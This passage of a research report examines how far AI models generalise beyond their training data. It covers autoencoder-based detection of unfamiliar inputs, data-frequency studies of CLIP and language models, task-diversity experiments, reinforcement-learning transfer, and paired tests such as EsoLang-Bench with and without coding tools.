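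Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the list inaccurately and for using too many features. It therefore learns economical descriptions of the activations that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input should need more features, or leave a larger error, or both. Suresh and colleagues combined these signs in an energy score:

energy = (rebuilding error ÷ typical error) + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

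Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is how often it was active on the autoencoder's own training data. Rare features add more to the score than common ones.

Researchers trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so the researchers could be confident that typos would be unfamiliar to the model. They then added typos to a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost in a straight line, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The average energy score rose from 528 for clean text to 569 when half the words had typos.

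Suresh and colleagues then added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 67% to 51%, and its number of active features rose. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91% to 86%, but the researchers had no access to its activations, so they could not check whether its number of active features also rose.

The study's convincing evidence comes from the small model. Llama's training data surely includes plenty of misspelt web pages, so it is less clear that typos are out of distribution for Llama. The Llama autoencoder was also trained on a collection of chat conversations, so it measures distance from those conversations and not directly from Llama's training data. Typos change the surface of a text, and the tool might not flag an unfamiliar game described in ordinary English, where the difficulty lies in the strategy.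 The energy score was almost uncorrelated with two older measures of unfamiliarity on the same texts, so researchers can't assume that such measures all measure the same thing.

### An experiment with a known training set

The remaining option is to build a small artificial domain in which the training set is known exactly. Voigt and colleagues did this with their language of short arithmetic programs, and measured the distance between programs in two ways. For structure, they drew each program as a tree of operators, counted the small patterns in the tree and compressed the counts into 32 numbers. For behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed set of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed the result into another 32 numbers. Programs with similar numbers count as close. For instance, the programs x and log(exp(x)) differ in structure but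 produce the same curve.

The previous section gave their results for programs outside the training support. In the density experiment, only the frequency of each kind of program changed between training and test. One training sample favoured programs with unusual curves and another favoured programs with unusual structures. A third, which they called diverse, spread its choices over both. Every training set contained a million programs, so any difference came from the mix and not the amount. The models solved these shares of the test programs at the first attempt:

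| Training sample | Test: varied curves | Test: varied structures | Test: diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied curves | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Varied structures | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Diverse | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from about 10% to about 19% on unfamiliar tests. The 10% comes from the model trained on varied curves, which did worst outside its own kind of test. Compared with the model trained on varied structures, the improvement is only about 4 to 6 points. The diverse model also solved far fewer of the varied-curve programs than the specialist did.

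Voigt and colleagues attribute the diverse model's success to denser coverage of the test programs in its training data, as the distances suggest. On unfamiliar tests, the programs the specialist models solved were on average closer to their nearest training example than the programs they failed. With the diverse sample, almost every test program had a close neighbour in the training set, and the solved and failed programs were about equally close. If denser coverage explains the result, the experiment is not evidence that the model became better at handling programs far from its training data.

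Larger models did better on every test, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again. On programs with structures outside the training support, the shortfall widened as the models grew.

The models were much too small for these growth rates to carry over to frontier models. The largest had eight layers, and no training run took more than a day on a single graphics card. The experiment does show that a training set can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, and that a model's weakness may show up only in the narrow one. Voigt and colleagues suggest that frontier models score so highly on programming tests because internet-scale data contains a close neighbour for almost any test problem. This fits what Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, but neither group could test the explanation on a frontier model.

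### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

If researchers can't measure a test's distance from the training data, they can pick a test that is probably unfamiliar and treat the score as a sign of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks generally. This only works if models that do well on one unfamiliar test also tend to do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, OPT and OLMo 2.

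The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Boglioni and colleagues trained each model on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets and tested it repeatedly during training, both on that dataset and on seven others. A model that improves on the familiar dataset usually improves on the others too, and this alone would make all the scores rise together. So they predicted each unfamiliar score from the familiar one and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, much as effective robustness does. They then asked whether a model that scored higher than predicted on one unfamiliar dataset also did so on another.

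Scores on different unfamiliar datasets showed no general pattern of correlation. Scores on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. The raw scores also varied widely. One version of the largest OPT model reached 86% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

The study covers a single language task, and its models are far smaller than today's frontier systems. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pretraining. Their two detection methods were mostly inconclusive, and checking OLMo 2's open training data directly was harder than they had expected. Frontier models may well be more consistent, but until that is shown, a low score on Earthborne Rangers is mainly evidence about long card games of that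 sort. To generalise from this one game to AI systems as a whole, Epoch AI needs supporting results from tests that differ from the game and from each other.

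## What more and broader training data does

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at Saltmarsh, the imaginary card game, and the training data contains 1,000 games of bridge and no Saltmarsh. Adding another 9,000 games of bridge would increase the volume of the data, adding games of Saltmarsh would improve its coverage, and adding a few games each of several hundred other card games would increase its diversity. A larger crawl of the web does all three at once, so a better score from a model trained on more data doesn't show which change helped. The most useful experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed.

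### Frequency and success in image models

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from models that link images with text, because several of their training sets are public. The best known of these models, CLIP, learns from captioned pictures and can then sort new pictures into categories given only the categories' names. Researchers call this "zero-shot" performance because the model isn't shown labelled examples first. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how new the categories were to the models.

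"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests occurred in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pictures each. An occurrence counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. Across 34 models, including image generators, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

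Some illustrative numbers show what a log-linear law implies. Suppose a model that has seen 1,000 pictures of a certain bird recognises it 40% of the time, and every tenfold increase in examples adds 10 points:

score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(examples ÷ 1,000)

Reaching 40% takes 1,000 examples, 50% takes 10,000, 60% takes 100,000 and 70% takes a million. Going from 40% to 70% therefore takes a thousand times as many examples.

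Under the same formula, volume alone does little for rare concepts. Doubling the whole training set without changing the mix adds 3 points to every concept, so a bird with 1,000 examples stays 30 points behind a dog breed with a million until the dog breed approaches 100%. Larger crawls don't change the mix much. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four of the datasets were strongly correlated, at between 0.63 and 0.97, and that over two thirds of concepts were very rare.

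Models might also recognise common concepts more easily for other reasons, such as test pictures that closely resemble training pictures. To check this, the researchers took a training set of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Scores fell substantially, but models still scored higher on concepts that were more common in the training data. The same was true of models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

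Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, although the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. The drop isn't a clean measure of the effect of unfamiliarity, because most people would also find a wormsnake harder to identify than a goldfish.

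Later work changed concept frequencies deliberately, which gives better evidence that they matter. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that presents rare concepts more often during training. A model trained this way on half as many samples as a comparison model did better on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones. Since it was trained on fewer samples, the improvement must have come from the change in the mix or the way the method selected samples. The study also found exceptions to the log-linear pattern, including some frequent categories with low scores.

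New combinations of familiar objects are much less of a problem for these models. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects all occurred in its training data, but never together. When CLIP had to find the picture matching a caption, it did about as well on these as on combinations it had seen. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For example, an object seen 100,000 times and one seen 10 times have a geometric mean of 1,000, the same as two objects each seen 1,000 times, so a rare object lowers performance on a pair even when the other object is very common.

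This is compositional generalisation, but an easy kind. A program could find a picture of a violin and a skateboard by searching for violins and discarding the pictures without skateboards. In Saltmarsh, by contrast, the value of an eel depends on the reeds already in the row and on whether the player still has a lantern, so recognising each card separately isn't enough.

### Photographs and drawings

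CLIP also did well on sketches, paintings and cartoons of objects, on which earlier models trained on ImageNet's photographs had done poorly. It might have learned something general about objects, or its training data might have contained plenty of drawings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues first tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training pictures resemble the test pictures. They removed training pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures were. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than models trained on ImageNet. They concluded that high similarity alone could not explain CLIP's success.

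The group challenged that conclusion a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that around 11 million drawings and similar images had survived the earlier clean-up. They weren't copies of test pictures, but they shared the same style. The researchers trained a classifier to separate drawings from photographs, built a set of 57 million photographs, and compared CLIP models trained on equal numbers of pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the tests:

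| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Every row has the same number of training pictures, so the missing kind of picture explains most of the difference. Adding more photographs didn't make up for it. On most drawing tests, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of random web pictures, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures.

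There was still some transfer, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. In this case, broad training data reduced the need for coverage but didn't remove it.

### Facts in language models

Language models follow a similar pattern when they recall facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in average scores:

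quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, and S is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in the training data. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the output between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to the results. In the middle of the curve, which is nearly straight, ten times as many works on a topic added about 8 points out of 100, while ten times as many parameters added about 22 points within the Llama family of models. Gaining 22 points from more works alone would take roughly 600 times as many.

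Smith and colleagues suggest why size and frequency both matter. A network has to store more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. The network can recall a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Repeating a fact in training strengthens its signal, and a larger network has less interference, so it can recall facts that appeared less often. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

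Frequency is particularly important for this kind of test because nobody can deduce from general principles who wrote an obscure paper. The slope for references probably overstates how much a model needs to have seen a particular game, since a player can work out a good strategy from the rules.

Supplying information in the prompt may not fully make up for its rarity in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model, on questions whose answers the researchers could locate in its training data. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy still tended to rise with frequency when the prompt included supporting evidence. If larger models behave the same way, putting the rulebook in the prompt would not make them as good at an obscure game as at a famous one.

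How often a fact appears in training data doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) traced facts through pretraining and found that models learned some facts with no more than ten mentions and forgot some with over a thousand. The general relationship still holds, and it is visible in models' internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent a fact in a simpler, more regular form when its subject and object often appear together in pretraining. The researchers could use this regularity to predict how often a term had appeared. For models with public weights, this method might roughly measure how familiar a model is with a term without relying on test scores.

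### How variety can favour a rule over a list

Diverse training data can help a network handle cases absent from that data because it changes which solution is easiest to learn. A network can get its training examples right by storing a list of cases or by learning the rule behind them. A list of 10,000 cases takes up a hundred times as much space as a list of 100, while the rule stays the same size. With enough variety, the rule becomes easier to learn than the list, and it also works for cases not on the list.

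*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) showed this kind of change in small transformers. Each task used a different hidden formula. The model saw several inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for the next input. The researchers varied the number of formulas but kept the total number of training sequences fixed.

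When trained on up to about 64 formulas, the models did very well on those formulas but couldn't solve new ones. They behaved as if they were checking the examples against a list of known formulas. With enough training formulas, they could solve new ones too. In one set of smaller models, training on more than about 2,900 formulas gave much the same learning curve as training on an endless supply. The new formulas were of the same simple type as the old ones, so this is generalisation to closely related problems.

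Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, made the familiar associations actively misleading. Their models saw an example such as "cup hat cup", in which the first word is repeated, followed by a new pair such as "pen sky". The correct continuation is "pen". After "cup hat hat", it would be "sky". (The experiment used arbitrary symbols instead of English words.)

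In the most biased version of the training data, half the words appeared only in the first role and the other half only in the second. A model could then take a shortcut by repeating the second word of the new pair whenever the third word was a second-role word. At test time, the researchers swapped the two lists, so the model might see "hat cup hat" followed by "sky pen". The correct answer is "sky", but the shortcut gives "pen" because "hat" was a second-role word in training. Models trained on 100 words failed this reversed test, whereas models trained on a much larger vocabulary passed, even though their training data had the same bias.

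Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on examples of the two patterns, and added this difference to its activations on a new example. If the model represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words, answers switched only 5% of the time. With 500 or more, they switched nearly every time, even though every training set contained the same number of examples. Increasing the number of patterns from two to ten also raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%.

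Ordinary tests didn't reveal which solution a model had learned. When Li and Webb increased the bias, models still scored close to 100% on examples with the familiar associations, while the switching rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Even without diverse training data, models with small vocabularies eventually learned the rule if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

These experiments involve a single short rule with an unambiguous answer, and good play in a long board game probably can't be reduced to such a rule. More varied training data can also help just by including an example close to every test case, as seems to have happened in the program-synthesis study by Voigt and colleagues. Li and Webb's reversed test is harder to explain this way, because copying the nearest training examples would give the wrong answer.

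### Transfer from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a skill without making it useful elsewhere. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on sets of about 1,000 mathematics problems. Programs generated the problems from templates, so the researchers could control how the test problems differed from the training problems.

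The exploratory tests used harder versions of the same problem. For example, a model might train on counting rectangles in an octagon and then have to count them in a twelve-sided figure. The gains varied widely by subject. On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, training added 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it added 31 points at the trained difficulty and only 8 on harder problems. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

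In the compositional tests, the model trained on two skills separately and then had to solve problems that required both. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but accuracy on most combinations rose by about 6 points or less. Accuracy did not improve at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills in those pairs with a similar one, the gain shrank considerably, which suggests that transfer depended on a close match between the skills.

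The transformative tests required a different method from the one used in training. One problem asks how many words of length n can be made from three letters when there are only n − 1 copies of each. Going through every case is slow, and it is much easier to count all possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter. For five-letter words, this gives 3⁵ − 3 = 240. The case-by-case method worked well on the training problems, and accuracy on problems that needed a new method often remained at 0%. Accuracy on one group of problems rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method and had solved only the simple variants. On a matrix problem, training raised accuracy on the familiar version by 56 points but lowered it on the unusual version from 70% to about 40%.

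When a familiar method works on every training problem, training does not push the model to use another. Narrow training may even make the model more likely to use that method on later problems where it doesn't work.

The experiment can't show whether frontier models behave the same way. The model was small, and Sun and colleagues kept its training narrow to identify the source of any improvement. Frontier developers train much larger models on tasks from many fields, and Li and Webb's results suggest that such variety could make models less likely to rely on narrow shortcuts. OMEGA is therefore good evidence that training on a few kinds of problem does not necessarily transfer to new methods, but only weak evidence about training on thousands of kinds. Sun and colleagues also accept that targeted data could fix many of the failures, which would count as coverage as this report uses the term.

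### Buying skills one at a time

Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so a developer that spent $1 billion on tasks alone could buy between 500,000 and 5 million. If these tasks followed the illustrative log-linear law above, returns within a field would diminish quickly. At the lowest price, the first 1,000 tasks in a field would cost $200,000. Expanding to a million tasks would bring the total to $200 million and add 30 points. The same $200 million could instead buy 1,000 tasks in each of 1,000 fields. This gives some reason to expect that breadth would often be the better purchase, but no study has shown that the law holds for training tasks of this kind, and one task can be used for many attempts.

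Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks models are becoming more general one field at a time. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he argues that the public web gave language models much broader knowledge than earlier systems had, but that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many environments that cover only a narrow set of tasks.

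Ng's main evidence is a comparison with people, who see far less text and get far less practice but adapt to a wider range of tasks. He accepts that models generalise to some extent, and he expects this, together with piecemeal improvements, to keep progress rapid. He also allows that a breakthrough could make the process less laborious.

The opposing view is that transfer grows with scale, so larger models trained on more data will need less help with each new task. Some evidence supports this. Udandarao and colleagues saw a narrower gap in larger image models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one family of models.

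On the other hand, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that scale tends to help mainly with frequent facts. These findings are easier to reconcile if recall follows the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted. The curve's slope is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%, so a small increase in model size would help a half-known topic about five times as much as a barely known one. Recall of very rare facts would improve slowly at first, then faster once the model was large enough.

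Better recall of rare facts is only indirect evidence of transfer, though, because the facts were in the training data. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing unfamiliar material in *SuperValid*. They trained a series of models on the same data and measured how well each predicted newly written texts. Prediction errors fell steadily with scale. A language model had written the texts from web pages about subjects such as school mathematics and programming, so most of the ideas were probably familiar, although the wording was new and the researchers describe the texts as out of distribution. The models were also small, with at most 324 million parameters active at a time.

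If Ng is right, skills for which nobody has bought data should improve slowly, and the largest improvements should appear wherever developers have invested. If transfer grows strongly with scale, neglected skills should improve along with the rest. A middle position is also plausible, in which developers might still have to add skills one at a time, but each would take less data than the last. The finding that more photographs reduced the number of drawings CLIP needed suggests this. A developer could check this by recording how many tasks each new field required. Outsiders don't have those records, so they have to rely on scores from tests for which developers are unlikely to have bought data.

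## Known problems in unfamiliar form

One way to test out-of-distribution generalisation is to take a problem that models already solve and restate it in a form that is rare in training data. The tester gives the same model both versions and treats the drop in score as the familiarity gap.

In one simple game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 without reusing any, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three magic square whose rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the sets of three that add up to 15. If a model never loses at noughts and crosses but often loses the number game, the unfamiliar form is a likely cause.

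Unfamiliarity isn't the only possible reason models do worse at the number version of noughts and crosses, because most people would also play it worse than the grid version. They can see two crosses in a row on a grid, but have to do sums to notice the same threat among numbers. The main objection to paired tests is that the unfamiliar form may be harder in itself, even for people who have never seen either version.

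To rule this out, the tester has to use the same underlying problem and scoring for both versions, and give the model the same tools, the same number of attempts and a full explanation of the rare form. The two answers should also take about as much work. A model that averages one slip per thousand characters will finish a 100-character program without error about 90% of the time, but a 2,000-character program only about 14% of the time, however familiar the language is. People new to both versions should also find them equally hard, as the definition of the familiarity gap requires.

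### New numbers in an old problem

The mildest change is to replace only the numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) did this with school mathematics problems and found that models' accuracy varied from one set of numbers to another. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the conventions of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 5 + 6 = 12. Models did worse than in base ten, as most people would.

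*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a question so simple that this objection hardly arises. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers, varying whether the brothers or the sisters came first. They tested each model on each version at least 30 times with each of three prompts.

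GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. These swings don't show in the averages. GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models stayed well below 20% and some never gave a correct answer. On low-scoring versions, the most common answer was M, the number of Alice's sisters, which leaves out Alice herself, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

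The study has good controls within each model. Nezhurina and colleagues described the same kind of family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most models answered these questions almost perfectly in every version. These models could therefore read the question, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps.

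The swings in performance show that the models weren't applying a rule consistently, but not that sparse training data was the reason. Nobody knows whether four sisters and one brother is a rarer combination in training data than four brothers and one sister, so the results don't quite measure the effect of familiarity.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did better, but not consistently. OpenAI's o1-preview solved a harder question about cousins almost every time, while the smaller o1-mini scored close to zero. On a question about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time in one version and more than 80% in another, although only one number in the question had changed. The journal version of the study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), also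 reports that reasoning models improved clearly overall but still showed strong swings. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) similarly found that models trained with reinforcement learning could score well on benchmarks and still struggle with counterfactual versions of the problems.

The reasoning models in the Alice study, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, are well behind today's frontier. Retesting current models on the same question would show little about whether they generalise better, because the question has been public since 2024 and they may have trained on it. Nezhurina and colleagues already suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusually steady results came from training on the question.

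### New cases of an old task

A tester can also keep the form of a task and collect new cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results for an older and a newer version of a computer security test. The older version, ExploitBench, uses known software vulnerabilities, which may have been described in a model's training data, so OpenAI rebuilt it with vulnerabilities from the preceding three months.

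| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

A cap on turns lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer set, and the model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

Memorised vulnerabilities could explain part of Astra's 61-point drop, but the newer set may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of its 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. If only 12 were exploitable, for instance, the maximum score would be 60%, and Astra would have achieved about two thirds of that. Software makers also strengthen their defences over time, so recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit.

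The other model's results don't resolve this. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 67 points even with the higher figure, which could mean that the newer set is harder or that both models had learned about the older vulnerabilities. A better control would be a model trained before any vulnerability in either set became public. It couldn't have memorised either set, so a drop in its score would reflect difficulty alone. But a model that old might score close to zero on both sets.

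Difficulty is easier to match in school mathematics, where test writers can closely imitate existing problems. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), compared a well-known set of these problems with a newly written equivalent and found gaps of up to 8%. The comparison used older models and a different subject, so it doesn't show how much of the 61 points comes from memory, but it gives some reason to doubt that memory explains all of them.

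### The same program in a rare language

EsoLang-Bench changes the form much more drastically by requiring programs in languages that hardly anyone uses. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. An easy problem is to add two integers, a medium one is to compute a Fibonacci number, a hard one is to check whether the brackets in a string balance, and an extra-hard one is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program passes only if its output is exactly right for all six test inputs.

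The five languages are esoteric, meaning their inventors made them deliberately strange. All five can in principle express any program that Python can. As a rough measure of scarcity, Sharma and Chopra counted the public GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name.

| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Named variables and functions | 684,596 | 100% |
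| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid and run in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play performs the calculation | 11 | 2.5% |

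In Python, the sum of two integers takes two lines:

```
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a + b)
```

One model's first attempt at the same problem in Brainfuck was:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

Each comma reads one character into a memory cell, and the arrows move between cells. The loop in square brackets adds the second cell to the first, one unit at a time, and the full stop prints the result as a character. For the input "5 7", the program adds the character codes for 5 and the space after it, and prints one wrong character. A correct program has to turn digits into numbers, handle minus signs, add the numbers and turn the result back into digits, using the same eight commands.

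Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language. In the first of five conditions, the model received nothing else, and in the second it also saw three solved examples. In the other three, it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results: alone, with written advice from a second model call acting as critic, or within a pipeline that separated planning from coding.

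GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. In the esoteric languages, no model solved a medium, hard or extra-hard problem in any condition. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 after it had seen its errors. This is 11.2% of all 80 problems, as shown in the table, and 89 points below its score in Python.

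Solved examples raised scores by less than one point on average. This is surprising because the list of examples includes problems from the test itself, such as printing "Hello World". If the models saw those solutions, copying them would have earned almost four points in each language, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace. Examples seem to help more when a language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study by Sharma and Chopra, reports raising accuracy in Pyth, which derives from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

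The types of failure also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language, and a larger share ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70–100% broke the rules. Models kept putting visible characters into Whitespace programs, even when the prompt forbade it. These percentages may be unreliable, because EsoLang-Bench's project page gives a different breakdown, in which most failures in Shakespeare occurred while the program was running.

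Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to scarce training data. The contrast with Python fits this explanation, but the differences between the esoteric languages fit it less well. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet models did far worse in it. The counts may be misleading, since the tag "whitespace" probably also covers tools that tidy blank space in ordinary code.

A bigger problem is that these languages were designed to be difficult, and the study has no human baseline. One of the researchers solved most of the problems from the same documentation, using an interpreter (a program that runs the code) to check the answers. This shows that the problems are solvable, but not that a beginner would find Brainfuck as easy as Python, which is very unlikely.

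Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems can solve olympiad mathematics and that models write good code in less common but ordinary languages such as Rust. I don't find this convincing. These examples show that models don't always fail at a task just because it is hard, but they don't show how much harder Brainfuck is than Python for someone who knows neither. The researchers suggest a better experiment: training models on invented languages of equal complexity, with more examples of some than of others. Until someone runs it, the 89-point drop is best treated as an upper estimate of the familiarity gap under these conditions.

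### The same languages with tools

The low scores also depended heavily on how the models had to work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six models in a workspace where they could write files and run code without limit. Each model worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session, kept its files throughout, and could make up to three official submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

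| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
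| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. Its best results in these four languages averaged about 5% without tools, but it solved almost every problem with them. Its earlier scores therefore reflected weak elicitation more than a limit on what the model could do.

The strongest models often avoided writing the rare language themselves. To add two integers in Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. The generated program is about 500 times as long as the Python solution above, so the paired test doesn't hold the amount of work constant. Much of the drop in performance on Brainfuck probably comes from the amount of bookkeeping, which most people couldn't manage either.

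Sharma and colleagues then banned programs that generate code. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 5 in the earlier study, so working with an interpreter helped a good deal even when it wrote the code directly. Generating the code from Python helped more. The added benefit came from working in a familiar language, since JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python.

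Weaker models gained little or nothing from written advice about the strategy, but some improved when given a small library of helper code, which contained no solutions to test problems. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems with the advice, but solved 64 with the library. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never got beyond 7. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently struggled because they could not write such helper code themselves, not because they hadn't thought of it.

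These differences were hard to predict from scores on familiar programming tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from popular Python projects, GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%. In the esoteric languages, they are 88 points apart. The models ran in different harnesses, but when the researchers moved GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to Kimi's harness, their results in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 changed little.

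Training data coverage probably doesn't explain the high scores. Sharma and Chopra argue that esoteric languages have almost no commercial value, so developers have little reason to buy training data for them. Sharma and colleagues can't rule out that the training data included some code in these languages, and Brainfuck programs are available online. But most of the success seems to come from transfer from ordinary programming, helped by learning during the task. For instance, once Opus 4.6 had written reusable helper code, it could solve later problems with less effort.

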